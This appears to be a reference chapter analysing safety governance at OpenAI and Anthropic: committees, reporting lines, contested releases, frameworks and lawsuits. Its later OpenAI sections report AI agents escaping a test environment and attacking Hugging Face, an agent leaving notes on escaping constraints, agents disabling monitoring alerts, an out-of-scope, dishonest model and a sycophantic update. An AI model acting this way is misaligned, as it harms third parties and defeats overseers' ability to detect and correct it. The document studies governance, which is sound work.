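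Bartlett thought the agreement envisaged a "pretty active role" for the committee. Kolter told an interviewer that the committee could request delays until the company had taken certain precautions, but he declined to say whether it had ever halted or altered a release, because its proceedings were confidential. He partly answered that question in May 2026, when he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had formally asked for delays twice and that its requests for more data had held up other models.

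### Merging safety with research

Stan's *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (2026) summarises a Wired report of 10 July 2026 that OpenAI was bringing its safety and research teams under one leader. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Glaese. Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems since 2024, was leaving, and Jain took over as interim head. Stan counts this as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research lead.

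Chen argued that the merger would give safety an earlier and more direct role in decisions. A safety team that sees a model only when it is nearly ready has few options, since by then any serious objection means a delay. During training, researchers may still be able to change the data, add monitoring or restrict the model's tools with modest effort. The framework's Critical level also requires safeguards before anyone proposes a launch, so the people responsible for those safeguards need to know what the researchers are doing.

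The objection is that the merger makes one executive responsible for both the progress of research and the safety of its results. A finding that would delay a model now goes first to someone who also wants the model to succeed. Marshall's quality staff were in a similar position before the Challenger accident. NASA still keeps many of its reviewers close to the engineering work, for much the reason Chen gives, but its programmes do not fund the people who hold technical authority over them.

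Chen's merger could improve the safety teams' access to evidence while weakening their route to the directors. Suppose, with invented figures, that a finding has two separate routes to the directors and that each carries it intact 60% of the time. If the routes fail independently, at least one works 84% of the time (1 − 0.4²), so a merged organisation with a single route would do better only if that route were more than 84% reliable. But if the same launch pressure blocks both routes at once, the second adds nothing, and a merged route that works 70% of the time would be better.

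The objection also assumes that safety had a separate route to lose. OpenAI has published little about whom Heidecke answered to, and Stan's count suggests that safety had already been under a research lead for part of the period. The April 2025 framework gives the head of safety no right to take a dispute to the SSC beyond the policy on raising concerns, which every employee can use. If Jain has such a right in practice, and someone outside research helps to set her pay, Chen can give safety the earlier role he wants without much reducing its independence.

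The old arrangement was tested within days, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped from their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its agents were responsible. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of the restructuring, OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June and advised that there was no need to stop it.

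The warning signs and the decision to continue came before the merger was reported, so the order of events doesn't show that the merger led to the attack. The attack can't have prompted the merger either, because OpenAI did not yet know the attack had happened. If anything, the events of June count slightly against the old structure, under which the evaluation continued. They also support Chen's point about timing, since the harm occurred during testing and a review just before launch would have come too late. But they give no reason to think that a safety lead who answers to research would have insisted on stopping the evaluation.

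### The dispute over the Preparedness team

In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July (Dent, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, Engadget, 2026). OpenAI denied it. A spokesperson said that all the company's leaders for cyber, biological and chemical, and self-improvement risks reported to Jain (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, ETV Bharat, 2026).

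Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, added OpenAI's denial to an earlier article and noted that neither side disputed that senior staff in existing teams had taken over subjects such as biological and cyber risk. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report. The two accounts differ mostly on whether several specialists who work in different teams but report to one boss still make up a team.

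OpenAI's reply answers part of the criticism. Constantin had originally written that no single team now had the whole picture, and OpenAI had not previously named the executive the specialists reported to. That executive is Jain, who is therefore responsible for combining their findings, but it is less clear who does this day to day. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led the Preparedness team since arriving from Anthropic in February, stayed at OpenAI but moved to work on the risks of self-improving AI, according to Adnkronos.

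A central team is useful because the risks overlap. OpenAI warns in the framework that a model with strong cyber skills and enough autonomy could get past the company's technical controls and undermine its ability to manage every other risk. A cyber specialist might treat a finding of such skills as a security problem, while a central team would also ask how it affected the biological safeguards. But a specialist inside a research team may hear about the finding sooner. The arrangement becomes riskier if that specialist also builds the safeguards, because the people whose work the SAG has to judge could then also produce the Capabilities Report and the Safeguards Report.

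Frequent changes of leadership do harm in themselves. Jain was at least the third head of safety systems in about two years, after Lilian Weng and Heidecke. The company's ethics chief and chief futurist had also left recently, and ETV Bharat reported that some employees saw the reshuffles as a sign of instability while OpenAI prepared to go public. A new head of safety has to learn which managers to trust and which past decisions to question. Irvin Goldman was similarly new at JPMorgan when the trades grew fastest.

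### The critics' review of September 2026

Not For Private Gain published a review of OpenAI's compliance with the restructuring agreements in September 2026. Lawyers and advocates at Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and at Encode AI, who had opposed the restructuring, wrote it before the agreements' first anniversary. Of the 20 commitments they reviewed, they rated five as compliant, eight as presumed compliant and three as potentially noncompliant. They rated the other four as partly met, uncertain or not yet due, and none as clearly broken.

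The best evidence in the review favours OpenAI. The review quotes Kolter's trial testimony about the two formal delays and notes that he had met no pushback. So the committee has used its power, at least to ask for delays. The testimony doesn't specify which models the committee delayed, for how long, or what the company changed. The lack of pushback might mean that managers respect the committee, or that it has asked only for delays they could easily accept.

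The three ratings of potential noncompliance are not equally convincing:

- **Resources.** The review found no public evidence that the SSC, whose members are part-time directors, has staff of its own. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the foundation a grantmaking organisation. He was answering a question about research staff, so this doesn't prove that the committee lacks help. But OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing a number.
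- **Putting the mission first.** The authors infer from the Hugging Face attack and other incidents that the company may not be considering only its mission when it decides on safety. This is weak evidence, because an accident can result from an honest misjudgement, and the rule concerns directors' reasons, which outsiders cannot observe.
- **Independent directors.** Altman is the only director who works for OpenAI, but the authors object to others' business ties. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are significant customers. The memorandum, however, lets the company's board decide who counts as independent, so the complaint is really about the rule.

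OpenAI had also not designated a second foundation-only director when the review appeared. The review did not call this a breach, because the deadline was late October.

Their more serious concern is what the SSC knows. The public does not know whether anyone told the committee about the earlier escapes from test environments, or whether the committee took part in the decision to continue. The committee relies heavily on management for its formal information. Kolter receives what the company's directors receive, and the framework lets the committee demand reports from the chief executive or his delegate. The IIA's standards give a chief auditor a standing invitation to speak to the directors without an executive present, but neither of these arrangements gives one to a tester or the head of safety.

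The contract behind the approval right is also unpublished. According to the review, OpenAI has not explained what counts as a "safety and security" action. A release plainly counts, but a decision to continue an evaluation on 27 June, or to move the safety teams under a research executive, might not. California's attorney general receives a copy of the contract and could presumably check what it covers. His office sued OpenAI over its safety record in November 2026, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

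### Rewriting the framework

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. The company said the document, much of which dated from December 2023, no longer suited the systems it was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). It was rewriting the framework because of the Hugging Face breach and because Astra, its next major model, might have reached the Critical level for cyber capability.

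OpenAI wrote in its 2025 framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical level, and that it would halt further development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it classified Astra as Critical under the existing framework, and people had to judge the model while the standard for judging it was changing. The critics object that OpenAI was improvising its safeguards when it needed them. OpenAI could reply that it specified safeguards in a separate announcement, and that "expect" was not a firm promise to update the framework first.

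Management also has the final say over that standard. The SAG reviews proposed changes to the framework, and its recommendations follow the same path as those about launches. The chief executive or his delegate can therefore decide both where a threshold lies and whether to release a model that has crossed it. The SSC can intervene in both decisions, but to intervene in the first it would have to notice a change in wording that might not matter until several models later.

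In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026), to show how it complies with California's AI safety law and the European Union's code of practice. OpenAI said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. The critics say the newer document does not give the SAG responsibility for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold or whether its safeguards are good enough. California can penalise OpenAI for failing to follow the newer document, but if the critics read it correctly, OpenAI could bypass the SAG without breaching it.

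By 28 September OpenAI was working on a further framework for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to continue. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes them for training as well as release, which would give the safety staff some of the earlier role that Chen described. A written safety case also gives a reviewer specific claims to dispute, though its effect depends on who writes it and who can reject it.

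OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use inside the company, and another before public release. It says the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and overseen by the Safety and Security Committee. The 2025 framework made the SAG responsible for assessing every covered deployment. If OpenAI means the new wording literally, some decisions could now reach the chief executive without going through the SAG, which he appoints to advise him. The wording may only be loose drafting, however, as the post is for general readers.

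## OpenAI: safety findings on five planned releases

Between 2022 and 2026, disputes about safety findings on at least five OpenAI releases became public. OpenAI itself explained one case in detail, but most of the evidence on the others comes from former employees and directors, unnamed staff, or an outside group working only from published documents. Findings that managers accept and deal with quietly rarely become news, so these cases can't show how often the process works.

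### GPT-4 and the test in India

OpenAI released GPT-4 to the public on 14 March 2023. Microsoft, its largest investor, had already been preparing to use the model in its Bing search engine. The SAG did not yet exist, but the two companies shared a Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to approve releases of OpenAI's most capable models.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, told the New York Times in June 2024 that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in late 2022 without the joint board's approval. He said the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and then did nothing to stop a wider release. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used any OpenAI model, but later acknowledged that it had. A public sign of the test had appeared in November 2022, when a user in India complained on a Microsoft support forum that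 a chatbot called "Sidney" was misbehaving.

OpenAI's directors learned of the test by chance. Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, writes in *The Optimist* (2025) that an employee told one of them about the missed approval as the director was leaving a six-hour board meeting. Neither Altman nor Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had raised it during the meeting. Hagey also reports that Altman told the directors the joint board had approved three additions to GPT-4, but Toner asked for the documents and found that it had approved only one.

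A similar dispute arose over a later model, GPT-4 Turbo. According to Hagey, Altman told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that the legal department had said the model did not need the joint board's review. Murati asked the company's top lawyer, who denied saying so.

The missing approval for the Indian test was itself a finding, since it meant that the main check on GPT-4 had failed the first time Microsoft put the model in front of the public. The directors could hardly judge whether to rely on the joint board without knowing that. Altman may have thought that Microsoft should answer for the test because it ran it, or that a limited trial in one country was too small a matter for the directors. Toner could check Altman's statement about the three additions because there was a record to ask for, but the directors would probably never have learned of the Indian test if one employee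 had left the building earlier.

### GPT-4o and a week of testing

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The launch was an early trial of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, adopted in December 2023, which required tests for dangerous capabilities before release.

The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI's leaders had set the launch date and staff had squeezed these tests into a single week. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before testing began. An anonymous employee told the newspaper, "We basically failed at the process." *Openai safety concerns agi*, techyes' repost of an article from The Verge, also includes this quote.

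A member of the Preparedness team, also anonymous, told the Post that a week had been enough to complete the tests, but that the timing was tight and the team was rethinking its approach. OpenAI's spokesperson acknowledged that the launch had been stressful but said the company had not cut corners. Many of the employees who complained had expected the model to pass but objected that the tests had to fit a launch date that was already set.

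That September, the Wall Street Journal reported that safety staff had worked 20-hour days without time to check their results, and that a later analysis found GPT-4o more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed. OpenAI published its system card, the safety report for the model, on 8 August, 87 days after the launch. It rated GPT-4o "medium" for persuasion, and the framework permitted the release of models rated medium or lower. So the published result would not have blocked the launch, even if it had been available to staff in May. OpenAI had also held back the model's new voice features for further work, and outside testers had been using early versions since March.

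A short deadline does most damage to open-ended testing. Staff can run a fixed set of questions in a few days if they have enough computers, but finding a new way round the safeguards takes trial and error. Suppose, with invented figures, that testers find a particular weakness after ten days on average and are equally likely to find it on any day. The chance that they find it within T days is

1 − e^(−T/10)

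which is about 50% for a week and 94% for four weeks. Four times as many testers could do as well in one week if they worked independently, but it is hard to hire and train them for a date that has just moved forward. A model that passes after a week has therefore passed a weaker test, and the report that reaches the SAG may look the same.

The press accounts attribute the date to OpenAI's leaders. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that Altman brought the launch forward to beat Google and personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time. OpenAI denies that it is responsible for Raine's death.

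### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Much more is known about the next case because OpenAI published two explanations. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), is an unusually frank account of how OpenAI overruled its own testers.

The update made ChatGPT sycophantic. It flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI trains its models partly with reward signals, which score answers and push the model towards the kinds that score well. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, and OpenAI concluded that the new signal had weakened the one that limited sycophancy.

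Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated tests and gave the update to a small share of users, comparing their reactions with those of users on the old version. Both sets of results looked good. OpenAI also asked experienced staff to talk to the model at length, and some reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the automated tests measured sycophancy, although avoiding it was already among OpenAI's published rules for its models.

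OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good numbers because a few testers were uneasy. It launched the update and later described that decision as "the wrong call". OpenAI attributed the decision to "we" and did not name the person who made it.

The comparison of user reactions was poor evidence on whether the model was too flattering. Users who enjoy flattery will rate a flattering model higher, and testing it on more of them will only make the wrong answer look more certain. The testers had more relevant evidence but no figures to set against the metrics. Boisjoly had the same difficulty on the night before the Challenger launch. OpenAI's managers still had a fair reason to doubt the testers. Testers often dislike a change of tone, and OpenAI has not said how many earlier complaints of this kind proved unfounded.

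OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly identified sycophancy and had mostly worried about tone and style. But The New York Times reported in November 2025 that the team responsible for ChatGPT's manner had found the update too eager to validate users, and that staff had set up an internal channel to discuss sycophancy before the launch. If the newspaper is right, OpenAI's published explanation understated the finding, perhaps because whoever wrote it had only a summary of the testers' comments.

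The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

OpenAI announced several changes to its rules:

- Its safety review would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when it could not measure them well and the user metrics looked good.
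- It would give more weight to staff who test a model by talking to it.
- It would add tests for sycophancy.
- It would let some users volunteer to try updates early.
- It would announce even minor updates and describe their known limitations.

The first change matters most, because a tester's concern can now count without statistics to support it. But OpenAI did not say who would decide whether a concern was serious enough, or give testers a way to appeal if a product manager thought it was not. The Preparedness Framework wouldn't have helped either, because it covers biological and chemical, cyber and self-improvement risks, and OpenAI had dropped persuasion in the version it published nine days before the rollout began.

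### GPT-5.3-Codex and the wording of the framework

GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI launched on 5 February 2026, was the company's first model to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. Fortune (2026) explained that this rating meant OpenAI thought the model capable enough to help cause serious harm. The finding reached OpenAI's leadership without trouble, and Altman announced it himself. The dispute was over the safeguards that the rating required.

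The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, claimed that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments by launching the model. The group read the framework as also requiring safeguards against misalignment for a model rated High for cyber, and claimed that OpenAI had not put these in place. Such safeguards protect against a model acting against its developers' wishes, for example by deceiving them or sabotaging safety work. Fortune noted that SB 53, California's AI safety law, had made such commitments legally binding.

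OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous. It had tried to clarify this in the system card published with the model, writing that the extra safeguards were needed only when strong cyber skills occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy, and that its internal experts, including the SAG, agreed. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes.

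The rule's purpose gives OpenAI's reading some support. The danger the framework describes requires autonomy as well as cyber skills, so a model that soon loses track of its task would be less of a threat. OpenAI also had other safeguards against misuse by customers, which were not the subject of the Midas Project's complaint.

The timing is harder to defend. OpenAI decided what the rule meant in the launch document for the first model the rule affected. It could have amended the framework beforehand, as it had amended other parts in April 2025, so that outsiders could object before a launch depended on the answer. OpenAI's interpretation also made the whole decision depend on a second judgement, about autonomy, for which it had only indirect tests. The launch in the invented example at the start similarly depended on what "reliably" meant and which tests counted towards it.

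The SAG's agreement carries some weight because its members could see results that the Midas Project could not, but management appoints those members. The Midas Project could speak freely, but it depended on published documents, and the model was already in use by the time it had read them.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved the release because internal tests had found problems with the model's honesty and with staying within its authorised scope. A model that stays in scope does only what its user has permitted. For example, if asked to check one server for weaknesses, it doesn't test the neighbouring server. The two faults make each other worse, because users often have to rely on the model's own report to tell whether it has exceeded its scope.

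Reuters, which relayed the story, described the decision to stop the launch as OpenAI's. Under the framework, the chief executive or his delegate would normally make that decision after hearing from the SAG, and the SSC could impose it if they refused. Who stopped the launch shows whether the SAG's advice worked, or whether it failed and the SSC's authority to stop a launch worked instead. Because the SSC's proceedings are confidential, an outsider can't easily tell whether it ordered the halt or managers chose to stop because they expected such an order.

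This tested July's merger of safety and research. A finding from inside the merged organisation appears to have stopped a flagship release days or weeks before it was due. That counts against the simplest version of the objection to the merger, that a safety team under a research executive can't hold up a model that researchers want to release. But this is only one case, and two other explanations fit it about as well.

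One is that the Hugging Face attack had made this kind of finding very hard to dismiss. Before July, a report that a model sometimes exceeded its scope might have sounded like a technical complaint, but after the attack everyone at OpenAI knew what it could lead to. The Press Trust of India reported another incident in September, when an agent in a training run got round a restriction on internet access and OpenAI paused other work with its most capable models.

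The other is political pressure. On 4 August the attorneys general of several states wrote to OpenAI about the attack (*MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face*, 2026). In September California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation and served a subpoena, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). If OpenAI had released a model it knew to exceed its scope, it would have given investigators evidence against it.

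In the calculation at the start of this reference, the decision-maker bore half of a possible loss and chose to launch. Investigations raise that share, even though the safety finding stays the same. At 80%, their expected loss would be $16 million, more than the $15 million cost of a delay, so they would delay the launch.

The release of the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, helps a little in choosing between these explanations. OpenAI began rolling it out on 3 September, after the merger, the attack and the states' letter. None of these stopped the launch, although OpenAI did restrict the model's cyber capabilities. By the end of the month there was a new test result, a new incident and a formal investigation in California. The test result was probably necessary, and the pressure probably made it easier to act on. The rule changes of May 2025 may also have helped, since they listed deception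 among the problems that could block a launch. The merger is the least convincing explanation because it was in place for both decisions. A similar finding that threatens a launch when no regulator is watching would be a better test.

### California's lawsuit

Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 in San Francisco Superior Court. The suit mostly concerns development and testing rather than the releases described above, but it contains the most serious allegations so far about how the company treated warnings. The defendants are the company and the OpenAI Foundation, whose board includes the SSC. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes its allegations "on information and belief", meaning that the state believes them but does not claim first-hand knowledge. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance'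 Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that no court has ruled on them.

The California Attorney General alleges that in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped from their test environment and were misusing other organisations' resources. He also alleges that the company broke its internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models. According to the complaint, OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes some protections while it experiments with models, and told the public that it strictly controlled and constantly oversaw these experiments.

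"Ignored" and "missed" describe different failures. If someone received a sign and decided to carry on, the remedy would be a better escalation route or someone with the power to stop the test. If nobody noticed the sign, OpenAI needed better monitoring, and no reporting line would have helped.

There is some evidence that OpenAI missed warning signs. The states' August letter, *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face*, quotes accounts of an agent that left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to get free of OpenAI's internal constraints. It also quotes reports that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests. Four unnamed people quoted in the letter said the company often ran several evaluations at once, producing so much data that employees sometimes struggled to keep up. But if the critics' review is right about the advice of 27 June to let the evaluation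 continue, at least one warning reached people who considered it and made the wrong judgement.

The lawsuit also raises a problem that the older cases do not. OpenAI reported in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). At NASA and WorldCom, people softened or delayed existing findings, but an agent that disables an alert prevents the finding from being made, so the safety staff have nothing to escalate. To its credit, OpenAI found and published this itself, though Bonta now cites it against the company.

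Bonta attributes the attack to an internal culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. He has little internal evidence for this so far. He says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. Messages between testers and their managers would be much better evidence of whether anyone overruled a warning, and a court could order OpenAI to produce them. The complaint quotes current and former employees on the risk of a catastrophic loss of control "in the very near term", but this is a general forecast, not a warning about a particular test.

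The suit's best-known figure comes from the state's allegation that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK notes that these were cases the company reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. Their seriousness could vary widely, and the figure would be more informative alongside the total number of tests. Still, this many reported losses of control make it difficult to treat the Hugging Face attack as a freak event.

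OpenAI has rejected the state's account of its conduct. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told CBS News that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI developer has identified (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). He said the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand and correct its models' behaviour, and would keep working with Bonta's office. He told the Associated Press that the company's steps included publishing technical and independent reports, strengthening safeguards, and creating a framework for recognising when agents depart from their instructions. The Los Angeles Times reported that OpenAI had earlier called the attack a "warning shot".

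Pusateri's reply is fair about the technology, since other developers' models have also misbehaved in tests. But it doesn't address whether OpenAI's staff saw the signs in June or what their managers did about them.

The state is suing under laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. It wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, make the company give up profits from any misconduct, and impose penalties of $2,500 on each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by both defendants, the penalty would be only $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500). It could be far larger if the court counted a violation for every customer who relied on a misleading statement about safety. An order to change how OpenAI monitors its tests would probably matter more than either penalty, because it could give people who raise a finding a legal requirement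 to cite.

### The five releases side by side

The entries for GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-6.1 Astra rest mostly on press reports.

| Release | Finding | Who raised it | How long before launch | Who decided | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Microsoft tested it in India without the joint safety board's approval | An employee told a director; Kokotajlo later made it public | Months before the public launch in March 2023 | Microsoft ran the test | By Kokotajlo's account, the joint board did not stop a wider release |
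| GPT-4o | Staff had about a week for the framework's tests | Unnamed employees | In the final weeks before 13 May 2024 | OpenAI's leaders set the date; a lawsuit alleges that Altman refused more time | OpenAI launched on schedule; a later analysis reportedly found the model too persuasive |
| GPT-4o update | The model's behaviour felt slightly off | Expert testers | During final checks before 24 April 2025 | OpenAI, which did not name the person | OpenAI launched, began withdrawing the update on 28 April and changed its rules |
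| GPT-5.3-Codex | High cyber rating, allegedly without the safeguards it required | OpenAI made the rating; the Midas Project made the allegation | Rating by launch day, 5 February 2026; allegation within five days after it | The chief executive or his delegate, under the framework | The model stayed in use; OpenAI disputes the allegation |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Problems with honesty and authorised scope | Internal testers | Days or weeks before a planned October 2026 release | OpenAI, according to Reuters | OpenAI shelved the release |

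## Anthropic and Google DeepMind: who can stop a release

When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, outsiders could not tell whether managers or directors had stopped it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published a good deal about who makes such decisions, and Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory, has published less. Anthropic's policy and share prospectus are good evidence of who has the authority to decide, but they seldom record who made a particular decision. Readers therefore have to judge the one disputed episode, from May 2025, largely on Anthropic's stated reasons.

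### From risk report to decision

Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, is voluntary and deals with catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps people make biological weapons. Version 3.4 (2026) took effect on 8 July. The policy's main document is a risk report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Each report covers all the company's public models and some internal ones.

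| Step | Who acts | Can they stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the risks and draft the report | Anthropic's subject experts | No |
| Criticise the draft | Other staff, and usually trusted outsiders | No, but their comments go up with the report |
| Approve the report and the plans that follow from it | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Yes |
| Receive the report and the decision | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects most of the directors | Only by intervening afterwards |
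| Approve a report that relies heavily on comparisons with rivals' models | The board and the trust | Yes |

The Responsible Scaling Officer is the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. The officer interprets it, checks major contracts against it and oversees the resources for it. In the invented example at the start of this reference, the officer would decide what "reliably" meant and whether the safety team could pool its two sets of tests.

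The officer and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, together decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what the company may develop or release. Anthropic has published no rule for resolving disagreements between them. If both must agree, the officer can stop a release, which OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group cannot do, but if the chief executive has the final say, the officer can only advise. The policy also doesn't specify who appoints, pays or can dismiss the officer.

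Anthropic improves on most companies' arrangements by giving directors the internal criticism along with the report, so an executive can't easily reduce an 18% failure rate to "remaining issues tracked". At least 200 employees also see the unredacted report and could notice if a finding had disappeared. Until July, all staff with regular clearance saw it. Anthropic narrowed the group because some material was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company.

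But Anthropic publishes the reports on a schedule that is not tied to launches. When it releases a much more capable model between reports, it publishes a separate analysis of that model's risks. It does not expressly say that the steps in the table, including the notice to the board, apply to this analysis. The trust's regular briefings may cover the analysis instead.

### Complaints and outside review

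Staff can report a suspected breach of the policy anonymously or under their own names. They can go to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who does not report to the officer, and complaints about the officer must also have a route to a director. Anthropic promises to protect staff who report from retaliation. The board hears about all reports every quarter, including unsubstantiated ones, and hears promptly about any substantiated breach that poses a material safety risk. In February 2026 Anthropic gave staff a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach, and it published the revised procedure in March (Anthropic, 2026).

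These channels are for breaches. If Amodei and the officer followed every step but a tester believes they misread the evidence, the tester has nothing to report under this procedure. The policy has no equivalent of NASA's formal dissent, which would take the disagreement to the next level of authority. The tester's best option is to object in the internal comments while the report is still a draft.

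Anthropic must obtain an outside review in two situations. The first is when a report covers a "highly capable" model and the report's public version leaves out so much that an outside researcher could not judge the conclusions. A model counts as highly capable only if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI-driven research has roughly doubled the pace of progress. The second situation is when the trust asks for a review, a power it gained in April 2026. The trust also approves the choice of reviewers, who may have no financial interest in Anthropic.

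The reviewers receive the report within a week of the directors and have 30 days to comment, so their comments will usually come after the chief executive and the officer have decided. Anthropic says it will try to complete these reviews before the board and the trust consider a report, and may later require this. For now, the reviewers' comments can embarrass the company but cannot delay a release. A separate outside party checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but does not judge whether its decisions were sound.

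### What version 3 changed

In earlier versions of the policy, Anthropic made a simpler promise not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. If a model needed stronger protection than the company could provide at once, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 required Anthropic to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced that policy with version 3.0, which dropped the unconditional promise (Anthropic, 2026).

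Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead over every competitor. It also promises a delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is about to, can show that catastrophic risk is contained, and its own protections fall short of theirs. It makes no such promise when a careless competitor is close behind, which is probably the most common situation in a race. "Highly capable" is defined narrowly, so neither promise would apply to a model that helped experts design a new biological weapon unless it could also automate AI research, but Anthropic says it will keep strong safeguards against weapons misuse whatever its competitors do.

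The company defends the change as a response to a collective problem. If one careful developer stops while others go on, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one loses its influence. Whether this is right depends on how much of the danger simply moves elsewhere. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attacker succeeds 2% of the time with Anthropic's model and 3% of the time with a rival's, and never without a model. If Anthropic withholds its model and a share q of attackers switch to the rival's, the average success rate becomes

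q × 3%

which is below 2% whenever q is less than two-thirds. So withholding the model can make the public safer even when the rival's is more dangerous. The answer turns on a guess about attackers and an assessment of a competitor's safeguards, and the company making both judgements has a product to sell. This may be why Anthropic requires the board and the trust to approve any report in which such reasoning plays a major role. The chief executive and the officer, however, presumably decide in the first instance whether the role is major.

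Critics see the change as a retreat. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), expert graders found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* repeats a similar complaint by Nathan Calvin and Amodei's reply, which cited costly decisions such as delaying the Mythos model.

Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it could still pause in cases the policy does not cover, and it did so on 30 November. Reports differ on what it paused. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* describes a delay of at least six weeks, between November and January, in pre-training, the first stage of building a model. A pre-training delay is a weaker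 test of the authority to stop a release, because the model does not yet exist. Amodei, the chief executive, announced the decision himself and said that no safety incident had prompted it. The pause therefore shows that a chief executive can stop work when he wants to, but not whether anyone else could stop it if he wanted to go ahead.

### The trust, the founders and the share offering

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' returns against the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that this legal form permits directors to consider the public but doesn't make them answerable to it. Anthropic created the trust to supply some of that accountability.

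Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026 and listed them on 19 November. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust has a special class of stock that lets it elect and remove a majority of the board, currently four of seven directors. The seven co-founders share another special class, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors. Ordinary investors therefore cannot outvote the founders on these matters, however many shares they buy. Each continuing founder has one vote on how to use the founders' class, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

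On paper, this gives the trust more power in the boardroom than the founders have. But NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust has no direct power to dismiss Amodei. To stop a release he favoured, the trustees would have to learn of the danger in time and persuade their four directors to act, or replace those who refused. That could take longer than the weeks between a final test and a launch. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a single release without removing anyone. The trust has a similar veto only over reports that rely heavily on comparisons with rivals.

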